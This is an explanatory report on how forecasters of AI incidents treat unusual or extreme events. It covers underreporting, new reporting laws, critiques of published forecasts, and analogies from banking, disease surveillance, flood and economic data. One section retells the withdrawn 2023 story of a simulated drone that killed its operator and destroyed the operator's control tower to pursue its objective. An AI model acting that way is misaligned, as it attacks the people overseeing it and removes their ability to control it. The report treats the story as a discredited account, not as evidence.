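The same idea applies to the share of incidents that are severe. If that share is s among recorded incidents, the true share lies between (1 − ρ) × s, where no unreported incident was severe, and (1 − ρ) × s + ρ, where all of them were. In the example, four of the 24 recorded incidents are severe, so s is 17%.

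| Incidents unreported | Lowest possible share severe | Highest possible share severe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 25% |
| 50% | 8% | 58% |
| 98% | 0.4% | 98% |

The last row matches the example, in which the database misses 981 of 1,005 incidents. The true share, 0.5%, lies within the range, but the range is too wide to be much use. It can be narrowed by assuming that severe incidents are at least as likely to be recorded as minor ones, in which case the true share can't exceed the recorded 17%. The argument for deletion relies on the same assumption, but here it only lowers the upper limit, without deleting any recorded events. The assumption is reasonable for crashes and deaths but not for large harms spread thinly across many people.

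Putting an upper bound on the total loss also requires assuming a maximum loss per incident. If that maximum is $1 million, the 981 missing incidents could have cost between nothing and $981 million, so the total lies between about $4 million and $985 million.

Mengesha and colleagues use the recorded harm as a firm lower bound in their own estimates. The bound holds only if the forecaster has merged duplicates and the recorded harm really was due to AI. For Minab, AI's role is disputed. Removing real severe incidents would leave the lower bound valid but much less useful. In the example, it would fall from $4 million to $20,000.

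### What reporting laws will add

Mandatory reporting could make incident records less dependent on the press, but the main new laws cover few events and make little information public. The table lists their main terms.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
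| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Shorter deadlines | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None shorter than 72 hours | 10 days for a death, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| What the public will see | Anonymised annual summaries from 2027 | No required publication of individual reports | No required publication of individual reports |

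The Paypers, a payments news outlet, reported the New York terms in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027.

California's law covers "critical safety incidents". These include harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. They also include a developer's loss of control over a model, or the theft of its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), if somebody is hurt as a result. Some dangerous deception by a model counts even if nobody is hurt. According to Mengesha and colleagues, New York's law is similarly limited to catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. Most incidents in existing databases, such as scams and fabricated legal citations, would not qualify.

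Article 73 has a lower threshold for harm. It covers a single death or serious injury to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. But it applies only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. It was originally due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has since agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

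Attribution remains a problem under Article 73, because a provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Paeth and colleagues point out that some facts will be missing even when reporting is compulsory. A company may have kept inadequate logs, someone may have destroyed the logs, or a customer may have modified the system in ways its developer can't see.

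The Minab strike would probably fall outside these laws despite its death toll. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, though that exclusion might not apply here, since the UN mission saw grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The EU's Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes.

The laws will give outside forecasters little information about severity, even for the events they cover. Allmendinger and colleagues note that reports under the EU's Act go to authorities, not the public. California's summaries will combine incidents, so they may not show whether one event caused most of the harm. Without that information, a forecaster could not fit a tail index, identify an outlier or check whether someone else had removed one. They would still have to find the largest events through the press, the courts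 and official investigations.

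## How do published AI incident forecasts handle unusual events?

Published forecasts of AI incidents rarely delete unusual events, but those events often have little effect on the forecast. Most forecasts predict the number of incidents without regard to severity. Some also smooth the counts so heavily that a surge barely changes the result, or use severity ratings that rank a fatal crash below a complaint about misleading advertising.

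Few people have tried to forecast AI incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent and lists the choice of forecasting methods as an open problem. Two of the more detailed attempts, one using yearly totals and the other monthly totals, treat a sudden surge in incidents in opposite ways.

### A forecast of yearly totals

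In November 2025 a team at a forecasting hackathon built a model of the yearly totals in the AI Incident Database. It uses Poisson regression, a standard method for counts. Leaving out some terms that let the curve bend slightly, the model is

log(expected incidents) = a + b × year + c × (years since 2021)

where the last term is zero before 2021. The team added this term because recorded incidents began to rise much faster around then. They also gave recent years more weight and applied a rule against declines from one year to the next.

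To test the model, the team forecast each year from 2022 to 2024 using only data from earlier years. The table also includes the forecast for 2025 and the total later recorded for that year.

| Year | Forecast | Recorded | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 | 7% |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 | 19% |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 | 5% |
| 2025 | 302 | 362 | 17% |

All four forecasts were too low. The model's average error over the three test years was 10.6%, compared with 14.3% for a simple method that scaled up the average of the previous three years. The simple method was closer in 2022 and 2023, so the model's advantage came entirely from 2024.

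The 2025 total comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field. The comparison is inexact because the team's data contained 215 incidents for 2024 and Stanford's contained 233. Comparing growth rates avoids this problem and leads to the same conclusion. The model implied 40% growth from 2024 to 2025, while Stanford's totals show 55%. The forecast of 302 also drew on records for part of 2025, which should have made the year's total easier to predict.

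The forecast for 2026 looks low as well. The model's median was 438 incidents, but the database issued about 475 new incident numbers between the start of February and 27 November. Atherton notes that some of these are late entries for earlier events.

The median forecast for 2030 is 1,902 incidents, with a 90% interval from about 1,250 to 2,500. This assumes growth of about 44% a year. The team described the interval as a 6- to 11-fold increase on 2025, but they divided by 215, which is the total for 2024. Compared with their own forecast of 302 for 2025, the increase is about 4- to 8-fold.

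The interval is also less reliable than it looks. The team adjusted its width until it contained the recorded totals for all three test years. Three years are too few to test whether an interval contains the recorded total nine times out of ten, especially when the team used those same years to set the width.

### How the yearly model treats a surge

Poisson regression assumes that incidents occur independently. If they did, a year with an expected total of 302 would have less than a one in a thousand chance of reaching 362 or more. Real totals vary much more, partly because editors add related incidents in batches. The team widened the interval to allow for this.

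The rule against declines makes it easy to mistake a temporary surge for a lasting one. The team applied it with isotonic regression, which replaces a falling run of values with their average. If the fitted curve gave 300, 280 and 320 for three successive years, the adjusted forecast would be 290, 290 and 320. The team could also keep the forecast for the first year from falling below the last recorded value. So if editors spent a year clearing a backlog of old cases, the extra entries could raise the forecast for every later year. A forecaster who removed the surge as an outlier would make the opposite mistake if it turned out to be permanent.

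The model pulls each category's share of incidents towards its historical average and towards an equal split between the seven categories, which reduces the share of a category that has just surged and increases the shares of small ones. Incidents of malicious use rose from 39 in 2023 to 83 in 2024, or from 26% to 39% of the total, but the median forecast for 2025 was only 76, or 25%. The model forecast that social, economic and environmental harms would rise from 4 incidents to 20. The partial data for 2025 may also explain some of these changes.

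None of these settings makes the forecast reflect severity, because the model contains no information about it. An AI incident that killed a thousand people in 2030 would add one to the total, just as a fabricated legal citation would, so the forecast of 1,902 could be accurate however severe the incidents were.

The team acknowledged much of this. They described their results as forecasts of recorded incidents, not of all AI harm, and listed severity as future work. They also noted that their model assumes growth will continue indefinitely, although incidents should level off once most people and organisations have adopted AI.

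### A public-health approach to self-driving cars

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database involving self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems. The incidents occurred between July 2014 and February 2025, and 57% of the months in that period had none. The paper's main aim is to sort types of AI incident into phases, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion", much as health agencies do with epidemics. Abraham and colleagues argue that experts should decide the phase and use statistical models only as an aid.

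One step in their data cleaning resembles removing outliers. To correct for incidents not yet reported, they estimated how long reports usually take to appear, excluding delays that were negative or longer than five years. Such delays typically made up 8–13% of records. The exclusion seems to apply only to the delay estimate, not to the incident counts.

A negative delay means the report came before the incident, so at least one date must be wrong, but a delay of more than five years may be genuine. In their separate study of deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues found that incidents before 2019 often had delays of several years because people discovered them late. The curve they fitted to the delays for self-driving cars also implies that about 4% are longer than five years. Excluding these long delays makes the record look more complete than it is, particularly for harm that goes unnoticed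 for a long time.

### Comparison with mandatory crash reports

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days. These reports gave Abraham and colleagues a rare chance to compare news-based incident records with a nearly complete count. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AI Incident Database listed zero to four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions.

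The two series were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.123, so one explains only about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Allowing for a two-month delay in news coverage raised the correlation to 0.199, which is still too weak to rule out chance.

Abraham and colleagues also assigned every month to a phase twice, once using the AI Incident Database and once using California's collision data. The two assignments matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, which gives a κ (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of only 0.062. Agreement was low partly because the phases could not match in the 54% of months when the database had no incidents, since California had at least one collision in every month.

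The weak match shows that a monthly count based on news is a poor guide to how often self-driving cars crash. It does not prove that the database misses severe crashes, because most collisions are too minor to make the news, and the database also includes incidents outside California and cars with a human driver in charge.

An unusual event can push reported collisions and news-based incident counts in opposite directions. After the October 2023 crash in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the company suspended its operations, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the AI Incident Database, which draws on news reports, averaged more incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute the increase to a surge in media coverage. A forecaster who used only the news-based counts could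 conclude that the risk had risen, even though the company had suspended its operations.

### A forecast that returns to the average

For their forecast of self-driving car incidents, Abraham and colleagues used an ARIMA model, one of a common family of models that predict a series from its own past values and errors. The version they chose is equivalent to simple exponential smoothing:

new forecast = old forecast + 0.046 × (latest count − old forecast)

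The newest month therefore has a weight of only 4.6%. February 2025 had four incidents after adjustment for late reports, and the model then forecast 0.8 incidents for every month of the following year. The formula implies that the forecast before February's figure was about 0.65, so a month with six times the expected number of incidents raised it by only 0.15. Twenty incidents in the next month would have raised the forecast only from 0.8 to about 1.7.

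This is reasonable if the underlying rate is stable and each surge is temporary. After fatal crashes in 2016 and 2018, recorded incidents returned to their usual level within 6 to 12 months. But if the rate changed permanently, the forecast would take about 15 months to move halfway to the new level. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete without human help is doubling roughly every four months, and argue that models based on past losses will always be out of date. At that pace, task length would grow more than tenfold in 15 months.

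Smoothing has much the same effect on unusual events as replacing them with typical values. The high month remains in the data and the chart, but only 4.6% of its difference from the previous forecast affects the next one. Abraham and colleagues warn that the model's intervals may be too narrow in volatile periods, and say that their other methods better describe the "crisis dynamics that ARIMA treats as noise".

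The published 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 2.5 incidents a month. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a negative count is impossible and recommend a model designed for counts. The upper limit could also mislead readers into thinking that a month with four or more incidents is almost impossible. If incidents followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.8, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one such month in a year.

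Counting the 565 news reports rather than the 75 incidents they describe also makes a large difference. The study gives the unexplained variance of an ARIMA model as 64.85 in one place and 0.75 in another, probably because the larger figure comes from counting reports.

### Severity ratings that miss deaths

Abraham and colleagues also tried to account for severity. They gave each incident a weight based on an existing rating in the database and added up the weights for each month.

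| Rating | Weight | Incidents | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 33 | 33 |
| Minor | 3 | 39 | 117 |
| Substantial | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Severe | 50 | 0 | 0 |

No incident has the highest rating, although the data include at least two well-known deaths, those of a Tesla driver using Autopilot in May 2016 and a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in March 2018. Neither is among the three "substantial" incidents, so each has a weight of 3 at most. Those three are the Cruise crash, allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and a case about the navigation app Waze during a wildfire.

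This happens because the rating measures an incident's overall impact on national security, and a crash that kills one person has little effect on that. Abraham and colleagues point out the problem themselves and recommend that future incident reports use an established injury scale, such as the one US police use for road crashes, where a death has the highest rating.

The two ratings affect the results considerably. If both deaths had a weight of 50, they would account for about 36% of the total score for all 75 incidents. Even then, a crash that killed fifty people would get the same top weight as a crash that killed one, which in effect caps the harm.

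Abraham and colleagues found no clear trend in the number of incidents (p = 0.775) but a weak rise in the severity score (p = 0.078). The p-value is the probability of seeing a trend at least this strong by chance if there were no real trend. The researchers suggest that incidents may be becoming more serious while their frequency stays the same.

The estimates give little support to this. The number of incidents rose by 0.006 a month (about 1% of its average) and the severity score by 0.011 points a month (about 0.8% of its average), so the average score per incident did not increase. It is also unclear whether frequency was stable, because in another regression from the same study the expected number of incidents rose by 44% every 37 months (p = 0.007). Abraham and colleagues say the two results are not directly comparable because they measure time on different scales, but changing the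 time scale does not change a p-value.

Rating the two fatal crashes among the 75 incidents as severe would also reverse the trend in the severity score. The score would fall by about 0.005 points a month instead of rising by 0.011, because both crashes happened in the first half of the period.

### Adjusting for publicity

In a study of 296 deepfake incidents, Abraham and colleagues adjusted for media attention, measured by how often people searched for "deepfake" on Google. They wanted to separate real growth in incidents from growth in the number that people notice and report. In their model, a one-standard-deviation increase in searches multiplied the expected number of incidents by 1.88, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.121).

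The adjustment can hide a real surge in incidents, because serious incidents also make people search more. When searches are two standard deviations above average, the model predicts about 3.5 times as many incidents as usual. If that many occur, the adjusted risk is no higher than in a normal month, even if the incidents caused the searches. Abraham and colleagues accept that no statistical adjustment can fully separate real growth from greater vigilance.

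Three models then forecast the unadjusted number of deepfake incidents over the next 12 months. These incidents had averaged 13.2 a month from February to September 2025.

| Model | Incidents a month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 2.6 | 0–6 |
| ARIMA | 8.8 | 5–12 |
| Prophet | 16.4 | 12–21 |

The models differ mainly in how they treat the rise in incidents since 2023. The Gaussian process returns towards an earlier average, ARIMA settles at a new, higher level, and Prophet continues the upward trend. The average of the three forecasts, 9.3, lies outside the intervals of both the Gaussian process and Prophet. Abraham and colleagues therefore recommend planning for separate scenarios, but also give the average as a central estimate.

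All three models give every incident the same weight. Abraham and colleagues note that an early academic demonstration video counts as much as an international fraud worth millions of dollars.

### Other forecasts

Some forecasters use human judgement instead of a statistical model. In Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026), the drug company Roche asked the public to predict how many healthcare incidents and hazards the OECD would record from February to May 2026, after it recorded 103 in the same months of 2025. The crowd gave a 72.5% probability to a total between 105 and 134, and 2% to 165 or more. This is again a forecast of counts, and it includes hazards that harmed nobody. A severe event could raise the total more than it would in the AI Incident Database, because the OECD's software often splits a long-running story into several entries.

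The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) deals with extreme events directly. In May and June 2026, the institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among AI experts, 70% among superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) and 35% among the general public. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives a probability of roughly one in three by 2035 for both groups.

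With a threshold question, a catastrophe cannot disappear among hundreds of minor incidents. But the question does not measure expected harm, since an event that killed 50 people would count the same as one that killed 50,000. The answer also depends on which events forecasters attribute to AI. The Minab school strike, which by the UN mission's count killed 157 people less than three months before the survey, would meet the threshold if they regarded it as AI-driven.

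The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the probability of such an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Because these figures are medians, the most worried experts have little influence on them. If nine experts answered 1% and one answered 50%, the median would be 1% and the mean 5.9%. A planner who trusted all ten equally would need the mean to calculate expected deaths.

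None of these forecasts deletes recorded incidents for being extreme. Trout and colleagues left OpenAI's bulk deletion of shared links out of their incident index, but the index describes past years and is not a forecast. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (Enríquez, 2025) comes closest to outright removal, cutting off simulated losses at a low and a high percentile because the extremes are unstable.

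The extremes do make the average unstable, but cutting them off makes it too low. In the Pareto illustration, a cut at the 99th percentile would remove 46% of the expected harm. With simulated losses, unlike real incidents, the analyst can generate millions more and see how much the average still varies.

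## When is it right to remove an unusual report?

A forecaster should remove a report that is false, repeats another report or describes something the forecast doesn't cover. It can also be right to leave out incidents whose cause no longer exists, or to give past surges less weight when the aim is to detect new ones. None of these decisions should be based on the size of the harm.

The case for removal is strongest when a few large values dominate the total, because including one false value can then distort the forecast as badly as omitting a true one. Suppose the $910,000 loss in the chatbot example was really $9,100.00 and somebody left out the decimal point. Correcting the error lowers the year's total from $1,000,000 to $99,100, so leaving it in would make the harm rate about ten times too high. Supporters of removal can also fairly argue that a forecast is about the future, so it should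 exclude harm from a product nobody uses any more.

An outlier rule helps find such errors by flagging the reports most worth checking. But it can't establish that a report is wrong, and it misses errors that make a severe incident look ordinary, such as Cruise's omission of the dragging from its crash reports.

### The drone that "killed" its operator

At a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, seemed to describe a simulated test of an AI-enabled drone. IoT World Today's *AI Drone May 'Kill' Its Human Operator to Accomplish Mission* quotes his account, in which the drone killed its operator for keeping it from its objective. After the drone was reprogrammed to lose points for killing the operator, he said, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to control it.

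The story spread quickly, with headlines about a "killer" drone. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* reproduces the correction that the Society added to its website on 2 June. Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He also said the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated", according to DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023).

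A forecaster should leave this story out of any list of events because the person who told it has withdrawn it. A denial from the Air Force alone would have been weaker evidence, since the Air Force had an interest in denying the story. Even the original version described only a simulation, so anyone who recorded a death based on a headline would have recorded something Hamilton never claimed.

Removing the event doesn't rule out the risk. Tuquero (2023) reported in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed* that Hamilton still considered the scenario possible. IoT World Today also pointed to a 2016 OpenAI paper in which AI agents had behaved similarly. Experts could therefore include the story among the scenarios they assess, but it is not evidence of how often such events happen.

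It is unclear whether any incident database listed the story. The AI Incident Database's editorial guide separates incidents from "issues", which are alleged harms that have "yet to occur or be detected". The corrected story would fit better as an issue. Since the database accepts allegations, forecasters can't assume that its editors have removed the false ones.

### Duplicates and shared causes

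It is right to remove a duplicate, such as one of the OECD's extra entries on the Minab strike, as long as one complete record of the event remains.

A forecaster should add together several losses from one cause, not remove some as duplicates. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Standardised approach*, part of its international rules on bank capital, requires banks to group all losses with a common root cause into a single event. If a data breach leads to fraud against many customers and the bank must reimburse them, the bank records the combined loss as one event.

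Grouping losses can also keep an event in the data. Banks normally have to include events that cost at least €20,000. In one of the Committee's examples, an event costs a bank €16,000 in 2012 and €7,000 in 2013. Neither amount would qualify separately, but together they total €23,000, so the bank must include the event.

Suppose a faulty update to an AI chatbot costs 100 customers $10,000 each. Listing 100 separate losses gives the right total but hides that one failure can cost $1 million, which a single entry would show. But a forecaster who groups losses this way and then deletes the largest events will remove the failures that affected the most people.

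### Reports outside the definition

Whether a report belongs in the data depends on what the forecast is for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses of incident information, including preventing repeats, discovering new risks, evaluating safety measures and estimating risks for insurance. An insurer whose policies exclude war can ignore reports of military strikes because it won't pay for them, but someone trying to prevent targeting errors needs those reports most.

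The OECD's labels only partly show which reports to remove. The OECD's *Shield AI Demonstrates Autonomous Drone Swarm for Military Use* (2023) classes a demonstration as "complementary information" because it caused no harm and the article described no specific hazard. But the OECD's *US Air Force Tests AI-Enabled Drone in Live Missile Launch* (2026) lists a harmless test because of the future risks of autonomous weapons. A forecast of actual harm should leave out both reports, even though the OECD treats them differently.

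The decision is harder when people died but AI's role is uncertain. The OECD's *AI-Enabled Iranian Drone Strike Kills US Soldiers in Kuwait* (2026) treats an attack on 1 March 2026 as an AI incident, although it says only that the drone "likely" used AI. The attack killed at least four soldiers and wounded 18. A forecaster could reasonably require stronger evidence of AI's involvement, but should set that standard before looking at the death tolls.

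Some unusual values don't measure harm, such as the number of shared chat links OpenAI deleted in bulk. The argument for excluding that number would be the same if it were small.

### An event and its class

Telecommunications forecasters remove outliers because they consider the events behind them unlikely to recur. No event recurs in every detail. The two lawyers whose brief contained fabricated citations will not file that brief again, but other lawyers will rely on invented cases. Paeth and colleagues write that most AI incidents "are not unique and unreproducible events", because the same systems can fail many people in similar ways. When a chatbot has millions of users, even a small probability of error can affect thousands of them.

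Whether an event is likely to recur therefore depends on how broadly the forecaster defines its class. Suppose a chatbot caused the $910,000 loss by giving a customer the wrong account number for a large payment, and the developer has since fixed the flaw. The table uses invented figures for the past five years to show how the expected number of losses above $500,000 could vary with the class.

| Class of event | Losses above $500,000 in five years | Expected next year |
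|---|---|---|
| The same flaw in the same chatbot | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Any flaw in the same chatbot | 1 | 0.2 |
| Wrong payment details from any chatbot | 4 | 0.8 |
| Any error by any chatbot | 15 | 3 |

These estimates describe different risks, so they don't contradict each other. The chatbot's developer might need the second, while someone forecasting harm from all chatbots needs the last. In that wider forecast, judging each event by its own flaw would be a serious mistake. If developers have fixed all 15 flaws, the forecaster would delete all 15 losses and predict none for next year, although losses have averaged three a year.

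A class can also be too broad. A class of large losses from every kind of software failure would include many that a chatbot could not cause. A suitable class covers all the systems in the forecast and includes only events that could happen to them in a broadly similar way.

### Fixed flaws and retired products

A fix is good evidence against recurrence if the developer knows what caused the failure, has tested the correction and has installed it everywhere. If a fix justifies removing a $910,000 loss, it equally justifies removing a $4,000 loss from the same flaw, and a forecaster who removes only the larger one is still selecting by size.

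But removing every loss from a fixed flaw can produce a forecast that is always too low. If a different flaw causes a $1 million loss each year and developers fix it by December, a forecaster who deletes losses from fixed flaws will predict zero every January and be $1 million too low every year. Each fix may have worked, but the forecast leaves out flaws that nobody has discovered yet. To justify a lower forecast, developers would need to show that they are creating fewer flaws or catching more of them before release.

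Retiring a product raises similar problems. Its successor may use the same model, other companies may have copied the design, and customers may still run older versions. If none of this applies, past losses from that product are irrelevant to a forecast for the company's remaining products, but they may still be relevant to one for the whole industry.

Later incidents can show that a supposedly unique event belongs to a class. A forecaster might have dismissed the Lion Air crash as a freak combination of a faulty sensor and unusual software, until the Ethiopian Airlines crash less than five months later.

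The absence of later incidents is much weaker evidence when the event is rare. If a type of failure occurs independently and on average once every five years, there is a 67% chance that two years will pass without one, even if nobody has fixed anything. That chance falls to 5% only over 15 years. For a failure that used to happen once a month on average, three months would be enough. Waiting to see whether a rare, severe failure happens again takes too long, so the evidence has to come mainly from tests and knowledge of its cause.

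A forecaster who is unsure whether a fix will work can lower the estimated frequency of the event and leave its severity unchanged. Suppose a $910,000 loss would happen once every five years without a fix, and there is an 80% chance that the fix prevents it completely. The forecast should then include a 4% chance of the loss each year, which is an expected annual loss of $36,400.

### When banks may exclude a past loss

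Under the Basel rules, a bank that wants to exclude a past loss because it is no longer relevant must ask its supervisor for approval, and exclusions "should be rare and supported by strong justification". Supervisors consider whether the cause could occur elsewhere in the bank, so it is not enough for the bank to show that the same department is unlikely to repeat the mistake.

For a settled lawsuit, the bank must show that it has no similar or remaining legal exposure. For a business it has sold, it must show that the losses are irrelevant to the activities and products it has kept. The loss must also be large enough to matter, for example more than 5% of the bank's average losses. Unless the loss comes from a business the bank has sold, it must normally also have been in the bank's database for a minimum period, such as three years.

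The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision also considers the replacement of benchmark interest rates used in many financial contracts, which sounds like a unique event. A bank could lose money if it failed to find and change its old contracts in time. The Committee doesn't let banks exclude such losses, because they don't fit its description of one-off losses that are no longer relevant and leave no remaining exposure. That seems sensible, since a bank that overlooked contracts during one reform could do so again during another.

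Banks need this oversight because they benefit from excluding losses. A past loss can raise a bank's capital requirement for ten years, so excluding it after three would end the increase seven years early. An AI company forecasting harm from its own products has a similar incentive to decide that its worst incident was unique.

The rules also require a bank that buys another business to include that business's losses from the previous ten years, even though they happened under different owners. By the same reasoning, a company that takes over an AI product should include the product's past incidents in its forecasts.

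### Past outbreaks and new ones

Health agencies have good reason to reduce the effect of past surges when looking for new ones. The World Health Organization defines an outbreak as "the occurrence of disease cases in excess of normal expectancy", as quoted in *Supervised learning using routine surveillance data improves outbreak detection of Salmonella*. To apply this definition, an agency needs an estimate of the normal number of cases, and past outbreaks would make that estimate too high.

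Simms, Charlett and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system*, describe the method that the UK Health Security Agency runs every week:

1. The algorithm fits a model to weekly case counts from the previous five years, allowing for seasons and a long-term trend.
2. It reduces the weight of past weeks whose counts were far above what the model expected. It measures the difference with an Anscombe residual, which behaves roughly like a number of standard deviations, and reduces the weight when this is above 2.58.
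3. It calculates a threshold that the current week's count would have only about a 0.5% chance of exceeding if nothing unusual were happening.
4. It flags the week as a possible outbreak if the count reaches the threshold.

The reduced weight is inversely proportional to the square of the residual. Weeks with residuals of 3 and 6 both remain in the data, but the week with a residual of 6 has a quarter of the weight of the other.

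The same idea could help detect surges in AI incidents. Suppose eleven months had about 10 incidents each and one had 60 because of a wave of scams. A forecaster who sets the alert threshold at two standard deviations above the mean of all twelve months would get a threshold of about 44. Leaving out the surge lowers it to about 16, assuming the other months vary only by chance. A new month with 30 incidents would then trigger an alert, which it wouldn't have done under the higher threshold.

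But the baseline of 10 a month is a poor forecast of the annual total, because it implies 120 incidents and the year had 170. If a similar surge happens every year, the forecast will always be about 29% too low. An agency can sensibly use the baseline to trigger alerts and the full data to decide how many staff it needs over the year.

Some outbreak detection systems go further than reducing weights. *Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* describes software that filters possible outbreak signals out of animal health data to keep the baseline free of outbreaks. This filtering may make the baseline slow to adjust if the number of cases has risen permanently.

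During the COVID-19 pandemic, five years of history was little use for predicting the next day's cases, so Simms and colleagues shortened the baseline to 42 days. Testing then surged when English schools reopened in March 2021. Because the model adjusted for the number of tests, infections seemed to become more common when testing later fell, and more areas received a red rating. The team removed the adjustment and kept the unusual days in the data. Similarly, if an editor's research project adds many old AI incidents at once, a forecaster can date them correctly without deleting any.

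### Why flood engineers remove small floods

US guidance on floods nearly reverses the usual practice of removing large outliers. *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency* (England, Cohn and colleagues, 2018), also known as Bulletin 17C, explains how to estimate the size of floods that have a 1% chance of occurring in any year. Analysts usually start with the highest flow at a gauge in each year, and some of those annual peaks are very small or zero.

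Small peaks can distort estimates of large floods because the method uses logarithms. Suppose nine annual peaks have logarithms (to base 10) with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A fitted lognormal distribution puts the 1% flood at about 5,000 cubic feet per second. Adding one dry year with a peak of 1 cubic foot per second lowers the mean logarithm to 2.7 but raises the standard deviation to 0.99, which raises the estimated 1% flood to about 100,000. Bulletin 17C uses a more flexible curve, so this example only illustrates the problem.

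Small peaks also often have different causes from large floods. In dry regions, water may soak into the channel or evaporate before it reaches the gauge. The exact size of a small peak is little help in predicting what would happen in a severe storm.

The guidance recommends a statistical test that can detect several unusually small peaks at once. An older test often missed them because a group of small values increased the standard deviation, which made each value look less unusual. At Orestimba Creek in California, the newer test set the cut-off at 782 cubic feet per second for an 82-year record that included twelve years with no flow.

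Analysts keep the years below the cut-off but record each peak only as "less than 782", which removes the influence of its exact value. They count these years because the result is a probability per year. If half of all years had no significant flow, and a flood had a 2% chance in each of the other years, its chance averaged over all years would be 1%. Deleting the dry years would double that estimate to 2%.

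Large floods, by contrast, stay in the analysis because they are the events it is meant to predict. The largest flood at a gauge is sometimes more than twice the size of the second largest, and in some cases 35 times as large. England and colleagues tell analysts to check such measurements for errors and estimate their uncertainty, but to keep every extraordinary flood.

A forecaster estimating the probability of a very costly AI failure could follow the same approach. The exact sizes of thousands of trivial losses may have little bearing on that probability, so the forecaster can limit their influence on the fitted curve. But if the forecast gives a probability per incident, the forecaster still has to count them.

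### Economic forecasts after March 2020

Removing extreme data can improve one part of a forecast and worsen another. Lenza and Primiceri (2020) studied this problem in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, using US economic data from the start of the pandemic. Unemployment rose by 10 percentage points in April 2020, about a hundred times its typical monthly change.

A VAR, or vector autoregression, predicts several economic series from their own and each other's past values. Lenza and Primiceri changed how the model treats its errors:

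y(t) = prediction from past values + s(t) × ε(t)

Here y(t) is the set of economic figures for month t, and ε(t) is an error of ordinary size. The factor s(t) is 1 before March 2020 and larger during the pandemic. Its estimated values were about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May.

When the model estimates how the economic series are related, it divides each month's data by s(t). An observation's weight is therefore inversely proportional to the square of s(t), and April 2020 counts about 1/4,900 as much as an ordinary month. This is almost the same as deleting it, and deleting the three months gave very similar estimates. Treating them as ordinary months made the estimated effects of an unemployment shock explode, so deletion would be much better if those were the only two options.

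A model fitted without the pandemic months gives a narrower range of likely outcomes because it assumes that future errors will be as small as those before March 2020. In Lenza and Primiceri's model, the extra volatility shrinks by about 20% a month after May. If errors in May were 20 times their ordinary size, errors in November would still be about six times their ordinary size. For consumption, for example, leaving out the pandemic gave much narrower ranges, which Lenza and Primiceri considered too precise.

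Lenza and Primiceri assumed the 20% rate because they had no data from after May. In the original abstract, they wrote that ignoring the pandemic data "vastly underestimates uncertainty", but in the abstract of the published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they wrote only that it "may underestimate uncertainty". Because s(t) gradually returns to 1, their model's long-term forecasts allow for continuing turmoil after this pandemic but not for a new pandemic.

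Someone forecasting AI incidents could use the same division. They might leave out a month with a disastrous failure when estimating how quickly the number of routine incidents is growing. But they should put it back when estimating the range of possible harm next year, and they need a separate estimate of how often such months occur.

### What the four rules have in common

All four rules reduce the influence of data that would distort a particular estimate, and they do so without erasing the original observations.

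| Rule | What it estimates | What loses influence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | Capital for a bank's current business | Losses that are no longer relevant | Published losses before and after exclusions |
| Bulletin 17C | Probability of large floods | The exact size of very small peaks | The number of small peaks and all large floods |
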